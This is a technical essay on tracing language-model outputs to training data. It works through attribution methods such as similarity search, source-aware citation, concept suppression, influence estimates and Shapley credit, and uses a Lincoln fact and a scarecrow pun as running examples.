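Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test that includes passages with the right topic and the wrong fact. The presidents example would have failed it. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and continued pretraining nine models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on them. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the test questions. For Lincoln, an anti-document might describe his childhood, his election and the Civil War without giving his number. A method that detects only the topic should rank it about as high as the real source.

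They also asked the questions in disguised forms, for example inside a role-play or by an indirect route. The scores are the percentages of answers for which a valid source appeared in the top ten:

| | Best of 11 text searches | STEERFUSE | SCORINGMODEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Indirect question | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average of all five forms | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

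STEERFUSE combines text similarity with a comparison between the model's hidden states for a document and its output vectors for the answer's tokens. SCORINGMODEL, a small network trained on answers with known sources, learned to score the true source above the anti-documents and other plausible alternatives. Its success shows that a similarity search can learn to distinguish documents by the facts they state, at least when its training includes the right counterexamples. Guide Labs could try the same with its own index by training its encoder to separate chunks that differ only in a name or number.

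The 77% score probably won't hold in practice. The search covered a few thousand articles and their variants, compared with Steerling-8B's 11 billion chunks. SCORINGMODEL needs answers whose sources are already known, and nobody has these for ordinary pretraining data. Every method scored poorly on indirect questions, and that low score may be the most realistic one for users who don't phrase their questions like a quiz. The 11 text searches also leave out BM25, which is strange given its record in fact tracing. Because the questions contain invented names, BM25 might have been a strong competitor, at least on plain questions.

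Li and colleagues treat a high rank as evidence that a document supports the answer, but say explicitly that it does not prove the document caused the answer.

### Models that name their own source

A developer can train the model to cite its source instead of searching the training data afterwards. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, inserted an identifier into the text of every pretraining document. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about some of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier. Finally, they tested whether it could cite the remaining documents, which had appeared in pretraining but not in the fine-tuning questions.

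The 100,000 documents combined facts about invented people. One document states that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and also mentions people called Brown, Goodwin and Austin, so its identifier is "bro-goo-aus-joh". When asked where Johnston works, the model should give the employer and then the identifier. It can get only "joh" from the question, so it has to recall the rest.

Khalifa and colleagues report reasonable success, with little harm to the model's ability to predict text. However, putting the identifier only at the end of each document didn't generalize to documents the model had not been trained to cite, and training had to repeat each document several times with its sentences in a different order.

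Each fact also appeared in exactly one document, whereas Lincoln's number appears in thousands. The method couldn't scale to every chunk of a web corpus either. Telling 11 billion chunks apart takes about 33 bits per identifier, or about 45 gigabytes in total if the identifiers are arbitrary. Steerling-8B's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so the model couldn't memorise the identifiers even if it learned nothing else.

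*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the model name a dataset instead of a document. Each dataset has its own tag, and during fine-tuning the model learns to add that tag to its answer whenever the prompt starts with a debugging marker. Mo and colleagues argue that identifiers for single examples would take too much computation and misrepresent how models learn, since behaviour usually comes from many examples together.

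The tag was right about 96% of the time on average across five datasets and two eight-billion-parameter models. But a separate one-billion-parameter classifier, which had no part in writing the answers, was right about 98% of the time. The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and invented authors, so a model could do well by recognising the subject. Mo and colleagues changed some questions to multiple choice, and the tags stayed accurate even when the answer was a single letter. This rules out the possibility that the tags depended on the style of the answer, but a model could still recognise the subject from the question.

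A tag of this kind would help an engineer decide which dataset to inspect. For the Lincoln sentence, it might name an encyclopedia collection, and it would probably name the same one if the model had written "17th". In both methods, the citation is a prediction the model learned the same way it learned the fact, so it can be wrong for the same reasons. Someone still has to open the source and read it.

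### Documents retrieved when the user asks

Chatbots that search for documents when the user asks a question can cite them without tracing training data. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves a definite record of which documents the program added to the prompt, whereas a source inferred from the model's parameters is always uncertain.

The record doesn't prove that the model used the documents, which Khalifa and colleagues name as the main limitation of the approach. A model that already knows Lincoln's number could write "16th" and cite whatever page about Lincoln was in the prompt. But an experimenter can test for this by changing the page to say "17th" and asking again. If the answer changes to "17th", the model was relying on the page. This test takes seconds, whereas the equivalent test for a training passage would require another training run.

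Other systems write the answer first and then look for documents that support it. Khalifa and colleagues call this post-hoc attribution and cite evidence that its citations are often inaccurate. Steerling-8B's retrieval works in much the same order, but it searches only the model's training data. That restriction is a disadvantage for a user who wants to know whether Lincoln was the 16th president, because the best evidence might be a reference work missing from the training data or a correction published after training ended.

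### When the statement is false

Suppose a model makes up the claim "Abraham Lincoln kept a tame otter at the White House". A similarity search will still return the ten training passages nearest to that sentence, and they may look convincing. Some might describe the goats that the Lincoln family really kept there, and others the pets of later presidents. All ten could be accurate and relevant, but none would mention an otter.

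A simple way to test whether a passage supports a claim is to blank out the key part of the claim and try to fill it in from the passage alone. Given "Barack Obama was the __ president" and the article about Lincoln, a reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't complete the sentence, so the article doesn't support the claim, however high its similarity score.

If a model falsely claims that Lincoln was the 17th president, a passage that gives "17th" supports the claim and might have caused the error, though only a test of influence could confirm that. A passage that gives "16th" contradicts the claim, and a tool that lists it as a source without noting the contradiction is misleading. A passage that gives no number is only on the same topic.

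Chang and colleagues' results suggest that most passages won't state the error. They traced 1,592 wrong answers from their largest model and found passages stating the model's answer for only 28.5% of them. Many of these answers weren't really errors. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the key had Australia, although both countries have one. Far more of the passages matched only part of the claim, which is consistent with the model guessing.

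When asked for the language of "Présent", the model answered English instead of French. One of the top three passages was a web page that repeated many times that an entry was "only available in English". If that page did make the model more likely to answer "English", it did so through repetition, without making any claim about "Présent", so a fact-checker looking for a mistaken source would find nothing on it to correct.

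When no passage passes the test, the model may have guessed or combined several facts, or the search may have missed the source. An exact-match search of the full training data can narrow down these explanations. If "otter" never appears near "Lincoln" in any document, the model almost certainly didn't copy the claim. If a page does make the claim, that supports it but doesn't establish that it is true, because the training data contains many false statements. Checking whether the claim is true requires a source the reader has independent reason to trust.

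## Tracing a joke to training data

The scarecrow joke makes no factual claim to support, so the questions are whether the model copied it and, if not, which training text it learned to make such jokes from.

### Whether the joke is a copy

In early 2023, ChatGPT was probably copying its jokes, since most of those that Jentzsch and Kersting collected were already on the internet. When the researchers asked it to explain jokes, it accurately explained the ones that worked but also made up explanations for ones that didn't, so a good explanation was weak evidence that it could recognise a pun. Newer models may well have a wider repertoire.

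A model could write one original joke and repeat it a thousand times, or recite a thousand different jokes from a book, so repetition alone doesn't establish copying. Anyone can count repeats from the model's outputs, but proving that it copied a joke requires access to its training data.

An exact-match search works better for this joke than for the Lincoln sentence, because people retell the joke with few changes, and a page that contains both the question and the answer is almost certainly telling it. The search needs both halves because "outstanding in his field" is also a stock compliment, and the answer alone would match many pages praising surgeons and professors. Many websites put the answer on a new line. OLMoTrace rejects matches that run past a line break, so it would report the halves separately, and a user would have to check that they came from the same document.

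If the search finds nothing, the joke may still not be new. The model could have swapped the scarecrow for a farmer, or the award for a prize, and kept somebody else's pun. A second search should look for documents where "outstanding" and "field" appear near any word for a person, animal or object that stands in fields. If that search finds nothing either, the pun may be the model's own. No single page would be its source, so an engineer would want to know which texts the model learned wordplay from in general, and concepts might help find them.

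### Humour in the concept library

Madsen and colleagues give sarcasm and formal tone as examples of what a concept can capture. Their Atlas system collected tone from the start. For each chunk of web text, the Mistral model filled in a form that had a field for "style or affect" (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025, *Atlas*). The form for scientific writing usually left this field out.

The finished library has about 33,600 content concepts and only about 80 tone labels, which come from a fixed list. The paper mentions sarcasm only as an illustration, so sarcasm may not be on that list.

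Steerling-8B has at least one concept related to humour. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026), an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, reports looking up the tokens that each concept's vector raises most in the released model. For concept 30793, these include "jokes", "humor" and "satire". These words come from the model's weights and are not the concept's official name.

Concept 30793 is probably a content concept. Guide Labs numbered the concepts group by group, and the other groups have only about 126 labels between them, so 30793 should fall in the content range whatever the order of the groups. Its labels would then come from clustered tags, and a chunk could presumably get the label either for being funny or for discussing comedy.

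The top tokens fit the second reading better, since people use these words to talk about jokes. A review of a stand-up show might contain all three, and the scarecrow joke contains none. A judge who compared the tokens with the name "humour" would give the concept a high score, even though making the word "satire" more likely doesn't make a text funny.

Tone labels can also be too common to narrow a search, as "matter-of-fact" is in Guide Labs' newer library. The average chunk there has 6.90 tone labels and 5.68 content labels (Monson, 2026, *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*). A humour label would be rarer in that collection of educational text, and so more useful, but it would still cover every kind of joke.

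The size of the chunks makes this worse. The scarecrow joke is about 17 tokens long, and a chunk of web text ends at about 150, so one chunk from a list of jokes could hold about nine jokes of that length. They would all share the same labels, even if one was a pun, another an insult and another a story about a priest. A reader could correctly tell from the label "humour" that the chunk is funny, but not why.

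### Two readings of one word

The scarecrow joke is funny because "outstanding in his field" has two readings. He was excellent at his job, which explains the award, and he was out standing in a field, which is what scarecrows do. If we replace the scarecrow with a dentist, the second reading no longer fits and the answer becomes a plain compliment. If the scarecrow buys a hat instead of winning an award, the first reading no longer explains why.

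"Outstanding" is probably a single token, so anything that favours either reading adds to the same logit. Suppose "awards" adds 1.4, "farming" adds 0.9 and "humour" adds 0.2. A sincere sentence about a farmer who won a prize for his outstanding turnips could produce much the same list. The numbers would be exact in both cases, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the word in the joke had to fit two meanings at once.

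The named concepts may also account for little of the logit. When Morishige ran the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" through the model, known concepts accounted for 7–18% of the contribution at each token, and unknown concepts supplied most of the rest. If Steerling-8B has learned something about double meanings, that knowledge could easily be in a concept that nobody has named.

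Concept contributions become more useful when an experimenter compares several set-ups. Here are invented logits for "outstanding" after "Because he was", for four versions of the question:

| | Why did he win an award? | Why did he buy a hat? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarecrow | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Dentist | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The award raises the logit by 4.0 for the scarecrow but by only 2.5 for the dentist. The scarecrow and the award together therefore have an effect beyond what each has separately:

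$$(5.0 - 1.0) - (3.0 - 0.5) = 1.5$$

This would be zero if the two words acted independently. Each logit is a sum over concepts, so the 1.5 can also be split exactly among them. The share of known concept $i$ is

$$K_i^{\top} W_y \, \big(k_i^{\text{SA}} - k_i^{\text{SH}} - k_i^{\text{DA}} + k_i^{\text{DH}}\big)$$

where the letters stand for scarecrow, dentist, award and hat. This would identify the concepts that carry the joint effect, which no single breakdown can do. It still wouldn't prove that the model had worked out the pun. A model that had memorised the joke would also favour "outstanding" most when the scarecrow and the award appear together, so the experiment would need puns that aren't in the training data.

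Morishige explains that Steerling-8B works on blocks of 64 tokens and fills in the positions it is most confident about first. The whole joke fits into one block, so the model could write "outstanding in his field" first and then choose "scarecrow" to suit it. The breakdown for "outstanding" would then come from before "scarecrow" was in the text, and the evidence of wordplay would be in the breakdown for "scarecrow". An experimenter can avoid this by putting the joke's question in the prompt. If the model writes the whole joke, the trace needs to include the order in which the tokens appeared.

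### Suppressing the humour concept

A more direct test is to suppress the humour concept, ask the question again and see whether the joke disappears. Clarity, Guide Labs' chat product, lets users search for a concept, suppress it and compare the new answer with the old one.

Madsen and colleagues describe two parts to suppression. The program first subtracts the concept's direction from the hidden states of tokens the model hasn't written yet, from a chosen layer upwards. It then lowers the logit of every token $v$ that the concept favours:

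$$\ell_v \rightarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \max(0,\ e_c^{\top} W_v)$$

Here $e_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and $s$ is the strength of the suppression. The maximum prevents the suppression from changing any token that the concept disfavours.

For concept 30793, the second part would mainly stop the model from talking about humour. Suppose the product $e_c^{\top} W_v$ is 3 for "jokes" and 0.1 for "outstanding". At a strength of 2, the logit of "jokes" falls by 6 and the logit of "outstanding" by 0.2, so the model would probably still tell the scarecrow joke. The first part could have a larger effect, because it changes the hidden states from which later layers compute everything else.

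If the model now answers "Because he kept the crows away all summer", which has no pun, the concept probably helps produce jokes. If the model keeps the pun but drops an opening such as "Here's a joke for you", the concept probably affects only talk about jokes.

Suppression may also just damage the writing. When Morishige amplified concepts at a strength of 3 or more, the output collapsed into repeated tokens. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) tried to steer ordinary models towards qualities such as humour and creativity, and measured both whether the quality appeared and how much fluency the text lost. A test on Steerling-8B should do the same, and should compare the result with that of suppressing an unrelated concept, such as marine life, at the same strength. It would also need many runs, because the model's answers may vary even without suppression.

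The test should include both well-known and newly written set-ups. A model that has memorised the scarecrow joke may produce the punchline directly from "scarecrow" and "award", without using any general ability to make puns. If suppression removed new puns but not the old joke, that would be good evidence that the model produces the two in different ways.

Guide Labs has not published such a test for humour. In its main example of suppression, it removes landlord law from an answer about a rental deposit. The measurements in the same post, on 100 concepts, are for adding concepts to a text rather than suppressing them. Even a clear result for humour would show only that the concept affects jokes, not which training text taught the model to make them.

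### The Mathville story

The published example closest to a joke is a story by Steerling-8B in Guide Labs' March post. In it, a mathematician called Dr. Sumara in "the small town of Mathville" goes for a walk in the park and comes across a strange problem involving a sequence of numbers.

The post shows two retrieved passages. One seems to be the blurb of a children's book about a girl called Friday, who investigates missing homework and a Yeti at her school. The other describes a visit to an old farmer who has birds, ducks and a horse. Both have a simple style suited to children, and the blurb also has a puzzle to solve, so they are reasonable results for a similarity search.

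Guide Labs concludes much more from the two passages. It presents the example as showing how "mathematical storytelling" emerges from children's literature, and says that style has "traceable origins". Both passages resemble the storytelling, but the search returned no mathematical text.

Invented mathematics exercises are a more likely kind of source, because the story reads like the opening of one. "Mathville" is an unusual word, so an exact-match search of the training data would quickly show whether it contains other problems set there. If it does, those problems would be much better candidates than the farmer and his ducks.

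A similarity search for the scarecrow joke would presumably return other riddles, or perhaps cheerful texts about farms. The riddles could help someone learn what sort of humour the training data contains. But a riddle about a chicken could closely resemble the scarecrow joke in form without using a double meaning, and the similarity score wouldn't distinguish it from a pun.

Guide Labs has also published little about tone. Its release announcement says that concept attribution covers tone, but its examples are "analytical" and "clinical". Morishige's finding shows that the model has a concept for words about humour. TechCrunch suggested that one could trace a model's understanding of humour, but nobody seems to have published a trace of a joke through concepts to training text.

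### Measuring influence on style

Berdoz and colleagues tested how training text influences style, but they did not test jokes. They used their method DABGO, which compares copies of a model trained towards its own output with copies trained away from it.

Each copy takes ten small training steps. To stop the copies from forgetting everything else, the program makes smaller changes to parameters that matter a lot for the training data as a whole. The score of a training passage $z$ is the difference between its losses $\ell$ under the two copies:

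$$I(z) = \big|\,\ell(z, \theta_{\text{towards}}) - \ell(z, \theta_{\text{away}})\,\big|$$

A passage with a loss of 3.1 under one copy and 3.4 under the other scores 0.3, while a passage with losses of 2.80 and 2.81 scores 0.01.

It may seem odd that training on the output can reveal what the output was learned from. For a single small step of size $\eta$ in each direction, however, the difference in loss is approximately

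$$\ell(z, \theta_{\text{away}}) - \ell(z, \theta_{\text{towards}}) \approx 2\eta \, \nabla \ell(z)^{\top} F^{-1} \nabla \ell(x)$$

Here $x$ is the output and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. The formula is the influence formula with $F$ in place of the Hessian. Swapping $x$ and $z$ leaves the result unchanged, so the effect of the output on the passage equals the effect of the passage on the output. The equality is only approximate over ten steps and with the simplified version of $F$ that the program uses.

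Training towards the output and training away from it both help. On the Wikipedia model, with the top three passages per output, the tail-patch score was 22.5% for training towards the output alone, 83.4% for training away from it alone, and 101.2% for both together.

To test style, Berdoz and colleagues took their model trained on old books and prompted it with a sentence from a part of each book that they had kept out of training. One prompt, from Edward P. Roe's novel *His Sombre Rivals*, described confusion on reaching Centerville. The model continued with a garbled first-person account of a battle.

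DABGO's top passage came from another part of the same novel, where the narrator comes under fire. The tokens whose loss changed most included "I", "flag" and "bullets". Gecko, which compares text vectors, also found a battle scene in that novel. BM25 returned a passage about women "vaporizing" and men smoking, from a different romance. TrackStar returned part of a handbook on public speaking.

Over the whole set of book prompts, similarity did better with short lists and DABGO with long ones:

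| Tail-patch score (%) | 3 passages | 7 passages | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| Gecko | 143.9 | 291.4 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 112.2 | 235.6 | 470.7 |

Berdoz and colleagues suggest that this happens because many passages share the influence on style. That is plausible, and if humour works the same way, a list of three sources would leave out most of what taught a model to joke. But the lead changes more than once as the lists get longer, so the small differences may not mean much.

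The experiment also doesn't separate style from subject. The two battle scenes have the same author, war and narrator as the prompt, and any of these could explain why the methods found them. "Flag" and "bullets" mostly reflect the subject, while "I" at least partly reflects style.

For the scarecrow joke, an engineer could separate the influence of the pun from that of the subject matter by also tracing a plain answer to the same question, such as "Because he was excellent at his job". Subtracting each passage's score for the plain answer from its score for the pun should cancel much of the influence of texts about scarecrows and awards. The engineer would first have to drop the absolute value from DABGO's formula, because otherwise a passage that makes the pun less likely could look like one that makes it more likely. Copies of the joke should then rank highly. If puns about bakers and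 electricians also ranked highly, that would suggest the model had learned something general about wordplay, and retraining without those puns could test this.

Running this on a large model would take a lot of computation because DABGO needs two passes over the whole corpus for each output. For Steerling-8B, each pass would take about a third as much computation as pretraining did. The models Berdoz and colleagues used are small enough to trace, but they write garbled battle scenes, so they are unlikely to produce many good puns.

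Atlas labels could shorten the search by limiting it to chunks labelled as humour. This would be a sensible use of the concept, since the label would only pick candidates and DABGO would then estimate their influence. But the search would miss every serious page that calls a surgeon "outstanding in his field", and those pages may have taught the model one of the two meanings the joke depends on.

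## Why a correct trace may still not explain the output

Even if the concepts in a trace have accurate names and retraining has confirmed that the listed passages influenced the model, a user may still learn little about why the model wrote the sentence. One reason is that the same content often appears in many places on the web.

### A thousand pages that state one fact

Imagine that 1,000 training passages call Lincoln the 16th president. Without them the model gives "16" a probability of about zero, and each passage moves that probability 1% of the remaining way towards certainty. With $k$ passages in the training data, the probability is

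$$p(k) = 1 - 0.99^k$$

Real training is messier, but there too the hundredth copy of a fact usually teaches a model less than the first.

| Passages removed | Passages left | Probability of "16" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.99996 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.99996 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.993 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.634 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one passage lowers the probability by $0.01 \times 0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00000044. This is the passage's leave-one-out score, and it is the same for all 1,000 passages. The scores add up to only 0.00044, but removing all the passages together lowers the probability by almost 1.

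The contrast is greater for the answer itself. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) defines the value of a set of training examples as the test accuracy of the model trained on it. For a single question, accuracy is either 1 or 0. If the model answers "16" whenever the probability of that answer exceeds one half, any 69 of the 1,000 passages are enough, and an experimenter could delete the other 931 without changing the answer.

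Influence functions have the same blind spot, because the usual score for a group is the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, trace this to the straight-line approximation in the formula and add the next term. For a group $S$ in a training set of $N$ passages, the effect of removal on a loss $f$ becomes

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla f^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{i \in S} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i)$$

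Here $H_f$ is the curvature of $f$. The second term contains a product for every pair of passages. If $f$ curves upwards, this product is positive when the two passages push the model in similar directions. For $n$ identical passages, the first term grows with $n$ and the second with $n^2$. Suppose one passage contributes 0.001 to the first term and 0.00001 to the second. For 100 copies, both terms are 0.1, so the ordinary sum misses half of the effect. For 1,000 copies, they are 1 and 10, though the new approximation would also be less reliable for a shift that large.

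In tests on models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network, the corrected score predicted the results of removing a group much better than the sum did. Heo and colleagues also used it to choose instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, and it beat the competing methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, because those examples tend to be similar.

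Identifying every passage in the group is also hard. Deleting every page with "Lincoln" and "16th president" would leave the auction catalogue that mentions fifteen earlier presidents. Sindlinger and colleagues review retraining experiments in which removing or anonymising the names of people and places suppressed the learning of facts about them. But they also cite a study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled some facts even though no training passage matched both halves of the fact. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to likely guesses and to transfer from related facts. A model that has learned that Buchanan was the 15th president and Andrew Johnson the 17th has a fair chance of placing Lincoln between them.

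### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, gives each member a share of the group's total. Imagine adding the passages to the training data in random order and noting how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. A passage's credit is its average gain over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(\text{earlier passages and } i) - v(\text{earlier passages}) \big]$$

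The function $v$ is the probability that a given set of passages produces. In the example, a passage that arrives first adds 0.01, one that arrives hundredth adds 0.0037, and one that arrives last adds 0.00000044. Leave-one-out looks only at the last place in the queue, which is why its scores are so small. Shapley credit averages over every place:

| | One passage | All 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
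| Leave-one-out | 0.00000044 | 0.00044 (sum of scores) |
| Removing the group | – | 0.99996 |
| Shapley credit | 0.0010 | 0.99996 (sum of credits) |

This is a more sensible division, but it depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose one publisher owns 999 of the pages and a schoolteacher wrote the other. If we divide the credit among pages, the teacher gets 0.001. If we divide it between the two owners, there are only two orders in which to add them. The teacher's page adds 0.01 when it comes first and almost nothing when it comes second, so the teacher gets the average, 0.005, which is five times as much credit for the same text and model. Dividing by page also lets a publisher increase its share by posting more copies.

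Exact Shapley credit for 1,000 passages would require training on each of $2^{1000}$ subsets, a number with 302 digits. Even leave-one-out scores take many training runs to measure. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that needed 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of just 1,024 short sequences.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by calculating Shapley-style credit while the model trains. They report that the fastest version adds almost nothing to the training time, so it can be used in pretraining. The scores also apply to the particular model that the run produced, whereas retraining methods give the same scores for every model the procedure could have produced. The single-run scores are therefore better suited to a question about one sentence from one model. But a user who sees that a passage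 has a credit of 0.001 learns only its share of the responsibility, not what the model learned from it.

### How widely influence spreads

A short list of sources can be a good summary when the data is small and the topic distinctive. *Small edits, large models* (2026) applied MAGIC, which works backwards through training, to 236 documents, about half of them Wikipedia edits concerning animal welfare. On 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten top-ranked documents were all from these edits in each of five training runs. On general questions about the same subjects, the edits made up about half of the top ten, as expected by chance.

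*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to look for the pretraining documents behind toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

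This result partly reflects influence spread thinly over the whole corpus, but the document scores also combined three things: function words that toxic and harmless text share, odd tokens in harmless documents, and passages that really were toxic. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, scored tokens instead of documents, and penalised the worst 2% of tokens during training. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters. The same influence may therefore be diffuse when measured by document but fairly concentrated when measured by token, so a claim about its spread needs to state the unit.

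In large models, even the most influential training sequences are too many to fit in a short list. In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence. That 1% is about 100,000 sequences, so a list of ten shows only one in ten thousand of them.

How much a top-ten list omits depends on how quickly influence falls with rank. If the chunk at rank $r$ had influence proportional to $1/r$, the top ten of Steerling-8B's 11 billion chunks would have about 12% of the total influence. If influence were proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$ instead, they would have about 0.002%. The list could look the same in both cases, so a tool that estimates influence should also estimate what share of the total the list covers.

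The top passages may not even be the best ten to show. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, point out that the highest scores often go to near-repeats, or to outliers that score highly for almost any output. They measure how well a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients can rebuild the gradient of the output, $g$:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g - \hat{g} \rVert^2}$$

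The training examples that score highest individually may not be the most relevant as a group. Take an output with gradient $(1, 1)$ and three training examples with gradients $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$. Their products with the output's gradient are 1, 1 and 0.9, so a top-two list contains the two identical examples. Any average of those two is $(1, 0)$, which gives a relevance of 2. Replacing one of them with the third example raises the relevance to about 3.6.

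Schoenegger and Roth tested such choices on three models of up to about a billion parameters, with lists of 1 to 25 examples. Common rules, such as taking the highest-scoring examples, often did worse than picking at random. Their own method, which picks a representative list from the 100 most influential examples, did better. For the Lincoln sentence, a reader would probably learn more from one encyclopedia page, one list of presidents and one page about Buchanan than from three copies of the same quiz.

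### Between the training text and the answer

A trace leaves out most of the computation, in which the network processes the prompt and computes how active each concept should be. Even a complete list of sources covers only how the model got its parameters, and a concept breakdown covers only the last step before the logits.

In the worked example, "US presidents" had an activation of 0.8 and added 1.2 to the logit of "16". The sum takes the 0.8 as given and doesn't show how the model produced it. The earlier layers might have computed it from Lincoln's name, from the word "was", or from a layout that resembles an encyclopedia entry. All three would give the same contribution here but lead to different behaviour on the next prompt. The concept module has only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee covers particular attribution questions, and they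 do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

A trace can be right about what a model learned without identifying what the model used to produce a particular output. A model might have memorised the scarecrow joke and also have learned to make puns. Both sets of training passages would have influenced its parameters, and either ability could have produced the joke. To find out which one did, an experimenter would have to intervene inside the network while it writes. Matlin and colleagues treat the question of how data shapes a model's computation as separate from the question of which data contributed. The first question needs its own evidence, linking the data to the model's internal representations and those representations to its behaviour.

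The prompt matters as well. A logit depends on the prompt $x$ and on the parameters $\theta$, which depend in turn on the training data $D$:

$$\ell_y = F\big(x,\ \theta(D)\big)$$

"Why does the model know this?" asks what would happen if $D$ changed. "Why did it write this here?" also asks what would happen if $x$ changed. Here are some invented probabilities for "16" after "Abraham Lincoln was the":

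| | Trained with pages that give Lincoln's number | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for a fact | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Prompt asks for a false statement | 0.02 | 0.06 |

When the user wants a fact, the pages raise the probability of the right number by 0.88. When the user wants a false statement for a quiz, the same pages lower it by 0.04, because a model that has learned the right number can avoid it. If the model then writes "17th", searching for a page that caused this mistake would be pointless, because the instruction caused it and the accurate pages helped. The effect of the pages depends on the prompt, so no fixed percentage of the answer can be attributed to the training data.

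Steerling-8B's input attribution measures the prompt's contribution to the output by comparing each prompt token with the mask token. Redundancy can make these scores misleading, as it can with scores for training pages. If a prompt mentions Lincoln three times, masking one mention may change almost nothing, because the model can read the name elsewhere. Each mention would then get a score near zero, even if the output depends on the name.

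### Different accounts of the same prediction

Two models can predict text equally well and work differently inside. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best:

$$\{\theta : L(\theta) \le L_{\min} + \tau\}$$

One argument Madsen and colleagues make against explaining models after training is that an accurate explanation describes only the model that one training run happened to produce. Another run might produce an equally good model with a different explanation. They cite work by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly the same accuracy had explanations with opposite signs for the same feature.

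PRISM, the prototype model that Guide Labs helped to develop, provides a neat example. Ley and colleagues trained several versions on the same children's stories and compared their predictions in the sentence "And this is the dragon, he is very big and strong":

| Prototypes in total | Active at a time | Loss | Tokens that the top prototype favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.2513 | story, bird, and |
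| 1,024 | 8 | 1.2528 | dragon, knight, king |
| 4,096 | 16 | 1.2523 | prince, knight, queen |

The losses differ by at most 0.0015, so on average the models give the right token almost the same probability. Each breakdown is an exact sum for its own model, but a reader would conclude from the first that the model was following the general pattern of a story, and from the second that it had recognised a fairy tale about dragons. Ley and colleagues reasonably infer that developers should choose the more readable model when several perform equally well. This makes the explanation easier to read, but it also means that the choice of settings partly determines the explanation.

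Guide Labs addresses this problem by keeping the interface the same across training runs. The team chose the list of known concepts before training, the model in every run has to break its logits down into those concepts, and the mask token always represents a missing word. Madsen and colleagues accept that two runs will have different parameters, but argue that the terms of the explanation will stay the same.

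The terms would stay the same, but the amounts need not. Each run learns its own vector for "US presidents" and its own rule for activating it. Two runs could break down the logit of "16" like this (invented numbers):

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "US presidents" | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Other known concepts | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unknown concepts | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 6.0 |

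Coverage is 92% in both. Both breakdowns are exact, and they disagree about whether "US presidents" mattered.

The reply is even weaker for the unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one. Each run forms its own unknown concepts, so this part of the interface changes from run to run. In Morishige's test sentence, the unknown concepts contributed most of the logit.

Fixing the list of concepts also doesn't make it the right list. Guide Labs' newer library includes concepts for particular people, so an output traced to "US presidents" in Steerling-8B might be traced to "Abraham Lincoln" in a model trained with the newer library. Both traces could be accurate, and they would differ because of a decision the company made before training.

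A fixed list does have the advantage of making disagreement measurable. Guide Labs could train its 1.5-billion-parameter version twice with different random seeds, then correlate each known concept's contributions to the same thousand sentences across the two runs. Shared names make the concepts easy to match, whereas features from two sparse autoencoders have to be paired by guesswork. Madsen and colleagues argue from the model's design, not from such a comparison. Similar average scores wouldn't settle the matter, because the runs in the table above have the same coverage. If the correlations were high, the reply would be good for the known concepts.

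### Sources that the index doesn't contain

Developers train a modern model in several stages, and a search of one stage's data can miss text from another stage that shaped the output. Steerling-8B's index may cover only pretraining data, since Madsen and colleagues call it the pretraining data index and it has about as many chunks as the pretraining corpus. After pretraining, the model went through mid-training on 150 billion tokens, including instruction data and a collection of mathematics that the pretraining corpus lacked. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. If the index leaves out the mid-training data, a search for the source of a correct solution would return only pretraining text, even though the model learned much of the skill later.

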